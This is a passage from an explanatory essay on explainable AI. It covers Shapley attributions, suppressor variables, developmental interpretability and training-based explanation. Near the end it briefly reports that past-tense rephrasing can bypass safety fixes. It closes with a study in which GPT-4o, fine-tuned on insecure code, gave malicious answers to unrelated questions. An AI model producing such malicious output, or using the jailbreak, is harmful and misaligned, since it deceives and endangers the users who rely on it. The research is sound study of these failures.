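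|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Savings | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the interventional column, savings add nothing in either order, so income gets 2 and savings get 0. In the conditional column, savings add 1.8 if they come first and nothing if they come after income, for an average of 0.9. Income adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after savings, for an average of 1.1.

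*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the question each version answers. Interventional values describe how the score would change if someone forced a feature to a different value. Editing the savings on the applicant's form would change nothing, so 0 is correct. Conditional values describe how the expected score changes once we observe a feature. The 0.9 reflects the fact that someone who knew only her savings could predict her score quite well.

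Conditional values can mislead people who want a different decision. A rejected applicant with low income and low savings would see almost half of her low score attributed to her savings. She might save for a year, apply again and get the same score.

Interventional values can mislead an auditor. Suppose the law forbade the bank to use savings. The value of 0 for savings would be accurate, because the model never reads that feature, but an auditor who saw only that value would not learn that the scores closely follow savings.

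Interventional values also depend on how the model scores very rare kinds of applicants. To get the score for savings of 2 in the table, the method draws incomes from the whole population, and half of them are below average. Among real applicants with savings of 2, only about 2 in 100,000 would have a below-average income. This does no harm in the toy model, but a complex model trained on almost no such applicants may give them strange scores. For this reason, Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for managing financial and other risks. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional values for almost every purpose, because they thought that using conditional values confuses association with causation.

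Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional values on health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit. Conditional values gave it some credit and gave less to the features the model used. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help reveal when a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature, but they admit that a simple check for correlations could also do this.

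### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues think the right version depends on the application, and they tested one application suited to each. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions of the Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

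This result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is β(*x* − μ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when someone resets that feature to the average. The test confirms what interventional values measure, but it doesn't show that real applicants would benefit, because they can't reset some features, such as age.

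For the other case, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by adding up the measurements for 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes because they also give credit to genes that the model dropped. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests cares about these genes even though the model ignores them.

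However, interventional values did about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even someone who wants to learn about the data may not need conditional values, because choosing a suitable model can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that most uses of XAI call for attributions that are true to the model.

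### Why the features are correlated

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues criticise both versions for ignoring the causes of a correlation. Their causal Shapley values are based on how the model's expected output would change if someone changed a feature in the real world, including through any effects on other features.

If higher savings cause higher income in the toy loan model, perhaps through investments, the causal Shapley values are 1.1 for income and 0.9 for savings, the same as the conditional values. But if higher income causes higher savings, or if something else causes both, changing a person's savings does not change her income, and the causal values are 2 for income and 0 for savings. The same records fit all three possibilities, so someone has to supply the causal knowledge from another source.

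Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature but ignores the season. Interventional values give the same explanation for a 13°C day in autumn as in winter. Heskes and colleagues find this unnatural, because 13°C is warm for winter but not for autumn, and people usually explain things by comparing them with what is normal. This is a reasonable point about how people understand explanations, but the interventional values still correctly describe what the model does with its inputs.

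Practice remains divided six years after Chen and colleagues named the dispute. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the choice is "not a settled matter", and recent releases of popular tools such as TreeSHAP use interventional values by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead describes conditional values as standard. A person looking at a chart of SHAP values may therefore not know which kind it shows. It is also unclear how much the more realistic averages used in conditional values help. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit with human analysts, found that conditional values significantly increased the analysts' confidence but not their accuracy.

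### Suppressor variables

Sometimes a model relies on a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. Haufe and others warned about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) because brain researchers often read a model's weights as a map of where a mental process happens.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. A model has to predict a signal *z*, which is either 1 or −1. It has two inputs:

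*x*₁ = *z* + noise

*x*₂ = noise

The noise is the same in *x*₁ and *x*₂. By itself, *x*₂ is useless for predicting *z*, because the noise is unrelated to the signal. But the best linear model gives *x*₁ a weight of 1 and *x*₂ a weight of −1, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable.

If *z* is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the model correctly returns 1. With noise that averages zero, the interventional Shapley values are 4 for *x*₁ and −3 for *x*₂. The useless feature, *x*₂, thus gets an attribution three times as large in magnitude as the output.

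Conditional values reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Given only *x*₁ = 4, the expected value of *z* is about 0.76. Adding *x*₂ shows that *z* is 1, which raises the expected value by 0.24. But *x*₂ adds nothing if it comes first, so its Shapley value is the average of 0 and 0.24, or about 0.12, and *x*₁ gets 0.88. Wilming and colleagues show that LIME, counterfactual explanations and several other popular methods also give weight to suppressors.

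Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data (*Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2026). For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. Age would then get an attribution, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

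Haufe and colleagues conclude that current attribution methods cannot reliably check data or models, discover new relationships or find useful interventions, because all of these require information about the data-generating process. One of their examples is a hiring model that gives weight to sex, a protected attribute. If men do better than women on an entrance test for reasons unrelated to the job, the model might use applicants' sex to remove this advantage from the test scores. An auditor could mistake a large attribution for sex for proof of discrimination, but deleting that feature would bring the unfair advantage back.

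They extend this criticism to models that people can read directly, such as linear and additive ones. For example, anyone could see the asthma term in the pneumonia model, but they had to know about intensive care to interpret it. This is a strong argument for explaining the data as well as the model. The model still needs explaining because the data alone would not reveal whether or how a particular model uses age or sex. Haufe and colleagues also think explanations by example have similar limitations, so showing people training examples would not solve the problem by itself.

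### Is the attribution wrong?

A defender of SHAP can reply that the −3 is correct. Changing *x*₂ from 3 to 0 while holding *x*₁ fixed raises the output from 1 to 4. The model depends on *x*₂ and makes worse predictions without it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on a model from its relationship to the target, and accepts that suppressors can influence a model. Haufe and colleagues also acknowledge that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses.

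But they also question what it means to "use" a feature. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are readings from two sensors, and noise in the room raises both by 1. The output stays the same, so the model has in effect learned to ignore the noise. The −3 describes what would happen if one reading changed without the other, which may never happen unless a sensor breaks.

The reply justifies the calculation but gives up part of attribution's original appeal. Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a doctor comparing a list of important symptoms with what she knows about flu. If the list can include suppressors, an unfamiliar item does not show that the model is wrong. Attributions can still show people where to look, as when LIME picked out the word "Posting" in the newsgroup example.

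Some methods give suppressors a score of zero. One, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In the example, this is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use statistics from the training data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a method that reduces attribution to suppressors in more complex models.

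The term "false positive" only applies if attributions should describe the data, though. An engineer who saw a score of 0 for *x*₂ might decide that the second sensor was unnecessary and unplug it, which would make the model fail. A score of −3 would be more useful to her.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The defence of SHAP assumes that attributions at least describe the model correctly. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this for image classifiers. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset:

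- In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue.
- In the *balanced* version, half of all pictures had the watermark, so it was useless as a clue.
- In the original version, no pictures had it.

The models trained on confounded data clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 on balanced ones, while such changes affected the other models much less. If attributions reflect what a model has learned, they should have given the watermark much more importance in the confounded models.

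Instead, five popular methods, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of model, even those trained on pictures without one. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model.

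It may be correct to assign the watermark some importance in every model, since adding marks to a picture can affect the output. The models trained without watermarks did perform slightly worse when the pictures had them. But this doesn't explain why the attributions barely differed between models that relied on the watermark and models that did not. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding of brightness, so that bright areas had small numbers instead of large ones, the watermark received much less importance.

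These results concern images and methods designed for neural networks, so they do not show that SHAP fails on a table of loan records. But they weaken a well-known success story, in which a heatmap revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have done so, but a similar heatmap could have appeared even if it had not. Comparing how often the watermark appears in pictures with and without horses, or removing it and rerunning the model, would provide better evidence.

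### Linking a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan plays down the model's inner workings more than Lipton does. According to Boge and Mosig, she argued in 2022 that how much people can understand through a model is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. She did not think the limit came from the model's complexity or from its being a black box.

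Anyone can read the weights of a Lasso model, but a large weight does not show that a gene affects how patients respond to a drug. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues knew which genes affected the response only because they had invented the response themselves. With a real drug, even a perfect description of the model would not reveal this, so researchers would need laboratory experiments or other independent evidence.

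Räz and Beisbart replied, also in 2022, that researchers do not fully understand which features a deep network picks up. They hold that understanding how a network works means understanding its behaviour in general, not its relation to a particular target. On this view, a network can remain poorly understood even with excellent evidence that its predictions match the world.

Boge replies differently by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. People may not know how a model computes its outputs, and they may not know what it has learned from the data. He calls the second kind "what-opacity" and thinks it can break the link Sullivan cares about. If a network predicts a drug response from an unknown combination of genes, researchers do not know which biological claim to test. They might have plenty of evidence about individual genes and still be unable to connect it to the model.

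Boge's reply seems right for models that might have discovered something new. Sullivan's argument is stronger when people already know which pattern a model has learned, as with asthma and pneumonia, but not why it exists. Her argument also gives only limited support to explaining training data. A datasheet can describe exactly how researchers measured the genes without settling which genes matter, and the missing evidence may be in neither the model nor its data.

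### Methods without goals

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers usually invent a method first and decide what it is for only later, if at all. They think this problem arises before the choice between describing the model and describing the data. Their criticism covers attribution to training examples as well as to features.

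A language model classified 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Faithfulness tests appeared in 56% of the papers and user studies in only 11%. Feature attribution was a topic in 18% and training data attribution in 2%.

The last figure fits the complaint that XAI neglects training data. But it may be too low, because the search terms, like Adadi and Berrada's, could easily have missed papers about data. Moshkovitz and colleagues also checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, and agreed with 88% of them.

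They then surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% wanted to increase trust, and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, used by 70.6%. These figures imply that some people used feature attribution in projects meant to reveal patterns in data, where suppressors could easily mislead them. Many had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or popular, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, about three-quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful.

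Moshkovitz and colleagues ask five things of a paper that proposes a new method:

1. It should define precisely what the explanation is for and who will use it.
2. Its claims should be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove them wrong.
3. It should test faithfulness in a way that matches the stated goal.
4. It should describe a concrete use, not just promise to increase trust.
5. It should test the method on people in the intended setting, or use a substitute that researchers have validated for that task.

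They cite counterfactual explanations as a good example of a clear goal, because finding the smallest change that would alter a decision is a well-defined problem. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) admits that the team's own papers do not always meet these criteria. He is strictest about the second, and suggests that researchers consider removing claims that are hard to falsify.

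One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before there was much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could measure their progress by how accurate their predictions were, whereas XAI has no comparable measure. They do not want researchers to stop developing methods, and they exempt work on how models work internally that aims only at scientific understanding.

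Their diagnosis fits the dispute over Shapley values well. Once a bank says it wants to tell applicants which entries affect their scores, interventional values are the natural choice, and the bank can test them by changing the entries. A biologist who wants a list of genes to study needs a different kind of attribution. But stating the goal does not remove the choice between model and data. Even a perfect description of the model is not enough if the goal is to find misleading patterns in the training data, as suppressors show.

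## Explaining a model by how it was trained

Feature attributions start from a finished model. Some researchers would rather start with training, because people wrote the training code and can understand it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made an early case for this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights, the connection strengths between its units. Even with access to every weight, nobody can say how the network uses them to distinguish cats from dogs.

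### A short recipe

Lillicrap and Kording ask whether what a network has learned can be compressed into rules short enough for a person to understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three simple rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one exists for recognising objects, because the world is full of details that do not follow from anything simpler. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often carry them. A system that knows such facts has to store them. Researchers who tried to shrink networks that classify photographs could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, which is still far too many for a person to make sense of.

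The recipe for making a network is much shorter. Lillicrap and Kording list four parts: the architecture (how the units are arranged and connected), the loss function, the learning rule and the method of optimisation. They leave out the training data, and write that a person who had every image and label read aloud to them still "would not meaningfully understand their totality". They come close to saying that people should, at least for now, explain training instead of the finished model, but their argument also counts against explaining the data.

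Lillicrap and Kording's recipe also leaves out what a particular model has learned. The code that fitted the additive pneumonia model would have been the same even if hospitals had never sent patients with asthma to intensive care. But they were mainly advising neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works, and the recipe is useful for such questions. Someone who has it can change it to build a network for a new task, which they could not easily do with only the weights, since those do little except repeat the old task.

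### Interpretability creationism

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Naomi Saphra compares training with evolution. She writes that Europeans thought for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest felt honoured and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. After Darwin considered how such behaviour evolved, the bird seemed more like the victim of a trick. Saphra thinks researchers who look only at a finished network can invent equally pleasing stories, and she calls this habit "interpretability creationism".

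Part of a network might not do what it seems to do, for several reasons that have parallels in evolution. It may be left over from early training, as the human tailbone is left over from ancestors with tails, or it may be a side effect that never had a use, like much of our DNA. Parts can also depend on each other, as complex eyes depended on simpler light sensing. Or they can compete, as when an animal with a good sense of smell relies less on its eyes.

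Her own example comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote. They examined many copies of BERT, a Google language model, all fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. Their scores were similar on ordinary test sentences but varied on tricky ones. Given "The dog scared the cat", for example, a classifier that only compares words will wrongly accept "The dog was scared by the cat".

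To find out how the classifiers were related, Juneja and colleagues blended them in pairs:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of the two classifiers, and α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two classifiers lie in the same basin, a region of low loss. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. For example, if both classifiers have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.5 high.

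Classifiers that relied on the word trick blended well with each other, and so did those that avoided it, but mixed pairs had a barrier between them. Classifiers in the smaller basin treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger basin took account of grammar but tended to use a different shortcut, accepting any complete phrase from the first sentence as true.

The clusters might have formed because some runs got stuck in the worse basin, or because those runs were slower and would have reached the better one with more training. Juneja and colleagues could not tell which from the finished models, so they looked at checkpoints from a second task, recognising duplicate questions. Some classifiers near the edge of the worse cluster did move towards the better one, but those near its centre became more firmly attached to it as training went on. This suggests that a basin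 can trap a run, and a trapped run probably needs a fresh start with another seed rather than more training.

The classifiers in both basins were trained on the same data with the same code. Even someone who knew everything about the data and code would have had to test a classifier, or follow its training run, to find out which shortcut it used.

Saphra proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several training checkpoints, which would add to the study of finished models rather than replace it. She accepts that some claims about a model don't depend on its history, just as people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution. She also accepts that watching a training run does not establish causes. To do that, researchers have to change something during training.

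### How a network develops

A small field called developmental interpretability has grown up around this idea. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that a trained network uses to produce its outputs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes developmental interpretability as the study of how those computations form and change during training. It compares mechanistic interpretability to the anatomy of a grown animal and developmental interpretability to embryology.

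The best-known finding concerns *induction heads* in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier parts of a text it uses at each point. If a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B again, an induction head attends to the C that followed the first A B and makes the model more likely to continue with C. This lets the model continue patterns that first appear in the text it is processing.

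Olsson and others looked for the origin of this ability in 34 transformers. They compared the loss on the 50th token (a word or part of a word) of a text with the loss on the 500th, to see how much the extra context helped. According to Kendiukhov, the benefit was below 0.15 nats, a unit of information, early in training. In every model with more than one layer, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as induction heads formed.

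The timing could have been a coincidence, so Olsson and others also changed the architecture to let induction heads form within a single layer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, one-layer models then gained the ability, which they never did without the change, and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing a head from a finished model would have shown only that the model needed it, not that the ability arose because the head formed.

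In later experiments that tracked models during training, many heads developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the sudden jump. Some induction heads later turned into a different kind of head. An explanation of a model's internal workings can therefore go out of date if the developer trains the model further.

### Same score, different computation

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) connect this research to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Developers mostly work on alignment by choosing what a model learns from, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings. But two networks can fit the training data equally well yet compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that good test results are not enough to show that a widely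 used system is safe. They want to understand how structure in the data shapes structure in the model, and how that in turn determines how the model behaves on new inputs.

They use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, to explain how training could go wrong even with perfect data. Compare a simple solution *u* with a more complex and more accurate solution *v*. For a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible solution, the log odds in favour of the simple one after *n* examples are approximately

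*n*[ℓ(*v*) − ℓ(*u*)] + [λ(*v*) − λ(*u*)] log *n*

where ℓ is the average loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. Suppose the simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a complexity of 10, and the accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 20. After 5,000 examples, the log odds are −50 + 85 = 35, so the learner strongly prefers the simple solution. After 20,000 examples they are −200 + 99 = −101, and it strongly prefers the accurate one. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to *n* while the penalty for complexity grows much more slowly.

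In this example, the data favour the right solution from the start, but the learner needs a lot of data before it moves from a simpler solution to the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values are similarly complex and full of exceptions, and that a model might learn a rule of thumb that agrees with them in most training examples. Someone who read the examples would see the intended values but not the model's rule of thumb.

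The formula describes Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by adjusting parameters step by step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit this difference but point to experiments by Carroll and others, in which small transformers approached a simple solution before settling on a more complex one. The simple solution generalised while the complex one memorised the training tasks, so simpler solutions are not always the dangerous ones.

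This argument supports explaining the data in addition to the model. The model's internal structure is the middle link of the chain, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want better methods for interpreting it and for designing data. They quote a 2015 remark by Chris Olah, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on".

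They also discuss two objections. The first is that developers have made great progress by trial and error and can continue that way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that steam engines also improved by trial and error, until higher pressures caused deadly accidents and engineers needed thermodynamics. The second objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, and that astronomers learned what happens inside stars without going there. These comparisons suggest that theory is worth pursuing, but not that it will be developed in time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it quite plausible that the understanding needed for safety is out of reach.

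### "Why did the model develop this behavior?"

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attack on explaining finished models. Film crews say "fix it in post" when they leave a problem for the editors, and Biderman and colleagues think AI developers do the same. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to people's prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model still had the same bias.

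Biderman and colleagues say that asking why a model gave a certain output is useful to, for example, companies that care about product quality or compliance, but is "fundamentally limited" as science. They consider "why did the model develop this behavior?" a more scientific question, partly because an explanation of a training process can apply to every model the process produces. They also think a model's training history can correct mistakes about the finished model. For example, researchers once hoped to understand image classifiers through neurons that respond to only one class of object. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and subsequent work found that they were left over from early training.

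A rejected loan applicant might disagree, since a theory that covers many models could leave out what was unusual about the one the bank used. Biderman and colleagues argue about what science should study first, which does not settle what a bank should tell its customers. They also want to explain the whole training process, including the objective and the architecture, so their paper supports explaining the data only as part of that process.

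They suggest three tests of progress, each harder than the one before:

1. **Predict.** Researchers forecast a property of a model before training ends, or ideally before it starts. They can already do this for the loss, using scaling laws, which relate it to the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power.
2. **Intervene.** They notice during training that a model is developing a bad property, and change course.
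3. **Design.** They decide on a property in advance and reliably produce it. Nobody can yet do this for an image generator that should draw women as engineers, say, as often as women really are engineers. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to the real one is not enough.

Developers could pass these tests without understanding training. They may predict the next run from a curve fitted to earlier ones without knowing why the prediction works, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands. Biderman and colleagues therefore treat the tests as signs of progress towards a theory, not as the goal.

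For example, researchers predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise, without training it first, remains unsolved.

Progress on the other tests is patchy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that almost all the evidence for early warning signs inside models comes from researchers who already knew which ability had appeared and then searched the checkpoints for its beginnings. Some teams have made real forecasts. One, for example, fine-tuned small models and used the results to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. As for design, the Deep Ignorance project removed text related to biological hazards before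 training models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. But nobody has published a system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when something goes wrong and checks the result.

### Unicorns and questions

One of the experiments that Biderman and colleagues rely on tested how training data determine which rule a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right in two ways:

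- **The linear rule** moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front.
- **The hierarchical rule** moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which is correct in English.

The rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions never included a sentence like this, so they fitted both rules. A separate test used only such sentences. A model that always used the hierarchical rule would score 100% on it, and one that always used the linear rule would score 0%.

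In some versions of the training set, the models also had to repeat statements unchanged. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained 50 models on each version, with different random seeds. All the models scored 100% on sentences like those in the training questions, but which rule they learned depended on the statements. When there were no statements, or when extra clauses came only at the end of the statements, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When every statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", the models strongly favoured that rule.

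The variety of sentence structures in the training data also mattered. In another experiment, each training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements with clauses in the middle, but the number of different structures among the statements varied. With fewer than five, the models handled the structures they had seen but could not extend the rule to new ones. With five to 20, their test accuracy swung up and down during training. With at least 50, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

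Even so, the data did not always decide the result. When Qin and colleagues mixed the two types of statement, the models that settled down scored either about 0% or about 100%, depending on the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated the task with 80 seeds and again found two clusters of scores. When 90% of the relevant data favoured the hierarchical rule, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100% but some scored 0%, so an average over these larger models would describe none of them well.

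This is good evidence that data can explain why models generalise differently. The explanation partly passes the first of Biderman and colleagues' tests, since the data mixture predicts which rule a model is more likely to learn. But a developer who knew the mixture would know only the odds, and would have to test her own model on a few sentences to find out which rule it had learned. The vocabulary had only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks.

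### Grammar in BERT

A second experiment changed the training process but not the data. As BERT learns to fill in missing words, some of its attention heads start to focus on words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. This pattern seems to be the basis of BERT's grammatical ability, but it could be a side effect. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compared finished models trained with different seeds and found no correlation between the strength of the pattern and the models' abilities.

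The checkpoints suggested a closer connection. In all three runs that Chen and colleagues followed, the pattern appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the models did much better on a test of whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

Chen and colleagues then trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

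loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages the pattern, and a negative λ encourages it. The researchers trained three models for each condition. When they suppressed the pattern throughout training, the models never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. When they encouraged it throughout, the models improved faster at first but ended up worse than normal. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model after 100,000 steps, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The pattern therefore seems necessary for grammar, but it also seems to compete with something else that is useful to learn early.

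Nobody could have learned this from a finished model alone. But the experiment used only three models per condition, and the penalty may have damaged the models' grammar in some other way, since it directly discouraged them from using related words. The experiment supports explaining training and internal workings together. It gives little support to explaining data, because Chen and colleagues changed the training objective rather than the data.

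### Is there time for a theory?

Biderman and colleagues answer four opposing views, including the view of some engineers that experiments and benchmarks are enough because AI systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept this success but call it fragile, since a fix that works at one scale may fail at the next. Sceptics think networks are too complex, or training too random, for a theory to explain. Biderman and colleagues reply that scaling laws work despite the randomness, and that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes.

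A third group expects AI systems to do the research themselves, even if people cannot follow it. Biderman and colleagues object that this would produce better models faster without helping anyone understand how they fail. The objection is fair against research that aims only at higher scores, but weaker against automated research that produces predictions, because people can check whether these come true.

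The last view is that safety cannot wait, so developers should fix harmful behaviour after training. Biderman and colleagues agree that such fixes are often necessary, but blame them for many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, in which users prompt a model to break its safety rules. They cite evidence that the fixes are brittle. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can bypass them. But this does not show that a better understanding of training would have prevented the failures, and the experiments on unicorns and BERT are far from showing this for a commercial model.

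### The case for studying the finished system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think safety requires an account of how a trained system works as a whole. They explicitly set aside the architecture that programmers specify before training, which is part of Lillicrap and Kording's recipe, and focus on the structure the network acquires during training. Their main complaint is that XAI methods like LIME, though useful, are too piecemeal. Even many such explanations together would not show how a system's parts interact or how it will behave in new situations.

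Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made it possible to predict similar ones. The same weakness would be dangerous in a system that looks for weapons at an airport.

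Someone who knew how CLIP was trained might have suspected the problem too, since pictures on the internet often contain words that also appear in their captions. But that would have been a guess about what CLIP had learned, while the neurons provided evidence.

Kästner and Crook's main case study is the work of Olah and others on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team identified a group of neurons that detects curves, which spans five layers and involves about 50,000 parameters. The team tested the neurons on artificial images with different colours and fillings to check that they respond to curves in general, and not to particular curved objects. The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, using only what they had learned, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original neurons. This is an impressive answer to the doubts of Lillicrap and Kording,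 who wrote in 2019 that nobody had a good understanding of such networks. But it covers one ability in the early layers of one network, and a whole modern language model is much harder to explain in this way.

Kästner and Crook concede that this research is slow and expensive, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They hope that findings from one network will carry over to others. A study by Tigges and others, which Biderman and colleagues discuss, partly supports this hope. Tigges and others followed several language models through training and found that the general mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, but the components that carried them out kept changing. Researchers may therefore be able to reuse a description of the general mechanism, but may have to map individual neurons again for every model.

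For the most part, the two sides answer different questions. Kästner and Crook ask what a system will do and how, and they count research on how mechanisms develop during training as part of mechanistic interpretability. Biderman and colleagues ask why training produced such a system, and they consider studies of how circuits form some of the most promising work in the field. An airport deciding whether to switch on a scanner needs to know what that scanner will do, and even with a good theory of training it may learn only the odds that the scanner has a weakness. The company building the next scanner needs to know why training produced the weakness, because it could identify the neurons that confuse labels with objects and still not know how to train a model without such neurons.

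Kästner and Crook suggest that some understanding of a system's mechanisms could be a condition for using it where mistakes would be serious. Biderman and colleagues would rather put more effort into preventing faults, and they criticise mechanistic interpretability for usually describing a single model, often at a single checkpoint. As long as nobody can reliably design a model's behaviour in advance, the case for checking the finished system is stronger, because a developer has to decide whether to release that particular model, however it was trained.

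## What reading the training data fails to show

Even a developer who had read every training example could not safely skip that checking, because the data can cause behaviour that no reader would find in them. In some experiments, the examples had a visible fault, and the model learned surprisingly many other things from it. In others, readers could not find any fault.

### From insecure code to robbing banks

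In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

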